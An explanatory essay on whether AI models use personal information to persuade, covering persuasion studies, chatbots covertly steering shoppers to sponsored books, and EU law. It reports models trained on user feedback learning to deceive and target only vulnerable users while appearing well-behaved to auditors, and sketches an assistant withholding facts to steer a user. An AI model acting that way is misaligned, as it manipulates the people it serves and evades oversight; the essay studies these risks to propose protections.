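Market researchers adapted laddering from psychology, partly to help design advertisements. Reynolds and Gutman thought its main benefit was perhaps the insight it gives advertising strategists. An advertiser chooses a value from the ladders, then a "leverage point", the way the advertisement will connect that value to the product.

In a study of wine coolers, 58 ladders ended in a value, half in achievement and half in family or belonging. All ten that began with the drink's fizz ended in achievement, while all ten that began with its low alcohol content or how filling it was ended in family or belonging. An advertiser could therefore sell the same drink to some people as a reward for hard work and to others as something to share with friends.

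An advertiser can also try to create a link that people don't yet make. Few people in the study connected low alcohol with belonging, and Reynolds and Gutman saw an opportunity for a campaign to strengthen the connection. They report that people are not very good at recognising which of their own distinctions best explain their preferences. If so, an advertiser with the right data might predict a customer's choice better than the customer could.

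These campaigns targeted groups. An assistant could store one person's ladder and use it to write a message just for them, at almost no cost.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

Early results suggested that personalization can make messages more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to suit people's personality or political ideology. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants found these messages more persuasive than ones that were not personalized, and the messages also affected how much people were willing to pay or donate.

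In the best-known experiment on conversations, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a social or political question with either another person or GPT-4 (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025). Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2 per cent higher odds of moving participants towards its side than a human opponent without it. This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4 per cent of cases (1.812 / 2.812).

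That comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the information. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, a difference that could easily be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so GPT-4's odds were about 48.7 per cent higher with the information than without it. The paper originally called this gain statistically significant, but in September 2026 Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* saying that this claim came from a calculation error and the gain was not significant. The plausible range runs from a 2.9 per cent loss to a 127.6 per cent gain, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the information helped. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited the 81.2 per cent figure as evidence that personalization is "a decisive factor".

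A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalization had a small effect. In the study, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways, by putting information about the participant in the prompt, by training models on personalized conversations, and by training a reward model to choose the most persuasive reply for that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

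Telling the model to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalization had roughly the same effect as one or two extra claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

A follow-up also suggests that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. When they made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A company that wanted Ana's money might therefore do better by giving her twenty plausible claims than by finding the one word she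 responds to.

### Why the estimates differ

Some studies of personalized persuasion lack a comparison group without personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes three experiments by Lin and colleagues in which every participant talked to a personalized chatbot, and personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. When the researchers added a group without personalization in a fourth experiment, the advantage disappeared.

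Studies also measure different outcomes. A message can seem persuasive to someone without changing what they think or do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing what they gave to charity.

Personal information can also mislead the persuader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, messages that GPT-4 tailored to people's demographic details were no more persuasive than its general ones. One possible reason is that GPT-4 misjudged what people in those groups believe. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that their result doesn't rule out effective personalization, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026),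 charity appeals written for a different kind of reader consistently did worse than general ones. Correctly personalized appeals raised more money than general ones in only one of the two studies.

In a conversation, the comparison group may also get some personalization, because any chatbot can adapt to what people tell it. In an example from *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a client mentions being a "lab tech", and the AI persuader reframes the discussion to suit someone with a scientific outlook. A stored profile adds little if the person reveals the useful facts within a few minutes.

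Finally, a small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If personalization moved one person in 20 by 8.6 points and had no effect on the others, the average would still be 0.43 points.

### Has anyone tested a person's own concepts?

Most of these studies used demographic details, personality scores or political views. Knowing that Ana is a 45-year-old business owner is very different from knowing that she thinks sales from inherited clients shouldn't count.

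Hackenburg and Tappin's study came closer. In one method, the model received the participant's opinion on the issue and their own written explanation of it. This also added less than a point, even though it gave the model the person's reasons on the question under discussion. The researchers also tested moral reframing, which means presenting an argument in terms of values the listener already holds. This is much like using a ladder, but it did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Perhaps the models guessed the values wrongly, or wrote about values where they could have given evidence.

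Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested knowledge of values more directly in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*. A persuader had to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew everything about the proposals, while the listener knew only part. The researchers arranged the facts so that a fully informed listener would reject the persuader's favourite. To win, the persuader had to reveal some facts and withhold others, which is closer to manipulation than ordinary debate is.

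In the first experiment, the listener was a program that judged proposals only by its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 model won 65 per cent of games when it could see what the program valued and already knew, but only 6 per cent when it had to find this out. Human persuaders won 22 per cent and 29 per cent in the same two conditions.

In the second experiment, people played the listener using values assigned to them. o3 won 51 per cent of games without seeing those values, and seeing them made no statistically significant difference. Only 78 of o3's games counted, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the third experiment, listeners used their own values, and some persuaders saw their answers to a few related survey questions. o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, and the difference was significant when both could see those answers.

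The program could be persuaded only by facts that bore on its values, so a persuader had to know those values. People can also be persuaded by rhetoric, which doesn't require knowing their values. Ana's ladder might therefore be most useful to a manipulator when she is being careful, because it would show which facts to hide. For example, the software company could truthfully tell her that its program divides bonuses by sales, but never mention inherited clients.

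No study seems to have given a persuader someone's repertory grid, ladder or personal sense of a contested word. The existing evidence suggests that this information would make the persuader slightly more persuasive on average, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect for a word that someone cares about deeply.

### When the assistant has something to sell

Political experiments may also understate the risk in shopping, where the assistant chooses what the user sees. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

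| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book. That share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to sell, and labels barely reduced it.

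The chatbots personalized their descriptions of sponsored books more often than those of other books, by 65 percentage points. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot did more of this, but sponsored choices were more strongly linked to two other tactics, raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. If Ana asked an assistant to compare bonus programs, it could steer her the same way by saying that one "rewards results" and giving a dull list of features for the rest.

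The chatbots had no stored profile of the shoppers, and the sponsored books were not chosen to suit them. Salvi and colleagues think a real advertiser could do better by matching products to people. But choosing an e-book matters little, and people may be more careful when spending €1,200.

### Manipulation that nobody asked for

An assistant could learn to manipulate people even if no company told it to. Developers can train a model on its users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up after an answer. Such training rewards any answer that users approve of, and some users will approve of an answer that misleads them.

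Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

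This would be hard to catch. An auditor who checked conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of picking no vulnerable users and so seeing only good behaviour.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and their weaknesses were probably easier to exploit than those of real people. But the result matters for an assistant that keeps personal accounts, because the account could help it tell users apart. Suppose Ana gives a thumbs-up whenever a recommendation mentions her staff. Even if nobody decided to exploit her ladder, training on her reactions could teach the assistant to mention her staff to get her approval, whether or not they are relevant.

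### How a paraphrase can replace a meaning

An assistant could also change a person's concepts slowly, without trying to persuade them. Ana says that bonuses should go to people who won clients and put in the hours. The assistant shortens this to "performance-based" and uses the phrase in every draft. After a year she says "performance-based" too. The phrase suggests sales more than hours, so hours may gradually drop out of her idea of fairness. If the assistant then updates its record from her recent messages, it will find its own phrase there and treat it as evidence that it understood her correctly.

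Experiments with writing assistants make such manipulation plausible. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and standardized testing while an assistant suggested biased completions for their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the suggestions influenced people more than ready-made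 arguments did, and warning people before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. The researchers think people persuade themselves by writing the biased view as their own. Ana would do something similar each time she signed a bonus letter written in the assistant's words.

Repeated exposure can also change simpler judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs about a third of the time. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased.

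None of these studies tested whether an assistant changes what someone means by a word. Two of them used assistants that pushed one side of an argument, whereas errors in a paraphrase may have no consistent direction. The writing studies also measured attitudes soon afterwards, but Hackenburg and Tappin's team checked one month later and found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

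Akbulut and colleagues tested whether an assistant's memory adds to its influence. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile from a survey, and some had neither. People found all three more competent and useful as the days passed. Neither form of personalization made people more likely to accept impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations did accept plausible suggestions slightly more often, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it may be a chance result. Using an assistant every day may therefore matter more than what it remembers.

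Drift would be hard to notice from month to month. Suppose Ana rates dividing by hours a 4 for fairness, the assistant's phrase implies a 2, and each monthly report moves her rating 5 per cent of the remaining way towards 2. Her rating falls by only 0.1 in the first month, far less than people's ratings commonly vary within days. After a year it has fallen to about 3.1. The assistant could detect the drift by keeping dated records of her original words and ratings, and comparing new answers with the first record instead of the latest. It should also use her own words in drafts where they are clear enough.

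### What would protect Ana?

The simplest protection is to let Ana read and correct what the assistant has stored. This would help her catch a bad paraphrase, but it wouldn't show her how anyone used the stored information. She could agree with every word of her ladder and still not know that it had shaped an offer. Some forms of storage, such as a trained reward model, would also mean little to her.

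Deleting the account limits later use if the company also deletes copies and anything it derived from them. But if the assistant has already been trained on her conversations, removing the notes won't remove what it learned from that training. It could also relearn much of the same information from her next few messages.

The assistant could use the account only for the task that produced it. It would then use what Ana said about bonuses for bonuses and perhaps pay reviews, but not when she shops for software. But then it couldn't warn her that a program counts inherited clients, and she would want that warning. A better rule might let the assistant use her concept to check an offer but not to write one.

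An assistant should also restrict what it records. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuasion agent that talks to the same person repeatedly over several years. The agent stores the person's trust and receptiveness, the strategies that worked on them and what they conceded. To divide Ana's bonus pool, an assistant needs to know what she means by "fair", but not which arguments make her give in.

Separating the account from advertising would address the most obvious motive for misuse. After finding that labels had little effect, Salvi and colleagues suggested requiring companies to separate recommendations from commercial aims, along with independent audits of the instructions given to shopping assistants. In Ana's case, the system that chooses and words paid offers would have no access to her account, and the assistant that knows her would not be instructed to sell. This is probably the strongest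 of these protections, but it depends on someone outside the company being able to check, and it wouldn't stop manipulation learned from user feedback. To address that, developers would have to limit training on users' approval and test how models treat the users who are easiest to mislead.

### European Union law

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It took effect in February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments to the Act that the European Commission proposed in November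 2025 left this ban unchanged.

The Act's preamble says that a company need not have intended the harm, so the ban could still apply if a model learned manipulation from feedback. It also says that lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Misleading Ana into paying €1,200 for a program she didn't need would probably not count as significant harm. The ban would be even harder to apply to a gradual change in what she means by "fair", since that might never lead to one identifiable harmful decision. EU rules on unfair commercial practices have a lower threshold, but they protect consumers, and Ana would be buying for her firm, so she would have to rely on the narrower rules against misleading advertising to businesses.

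The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, gives her more practical rights. She can ask for a copy of the data a company holds about her, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. A company must collect data for a stated purpose and generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. It would therefore need a separate legal basis to turn an interview about bonuses into sales material. If she objects to direct marketing, including profiling for it, the company has to stop.

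The law also gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. A record of what someone means by "fair" or "just" might well reveal such beliefs, though a rule about inherited clients probably wouldn't. The company could still ask Ana for her explicit consent, and she might give it without realising that her idea of fairness could help someone sell to her.
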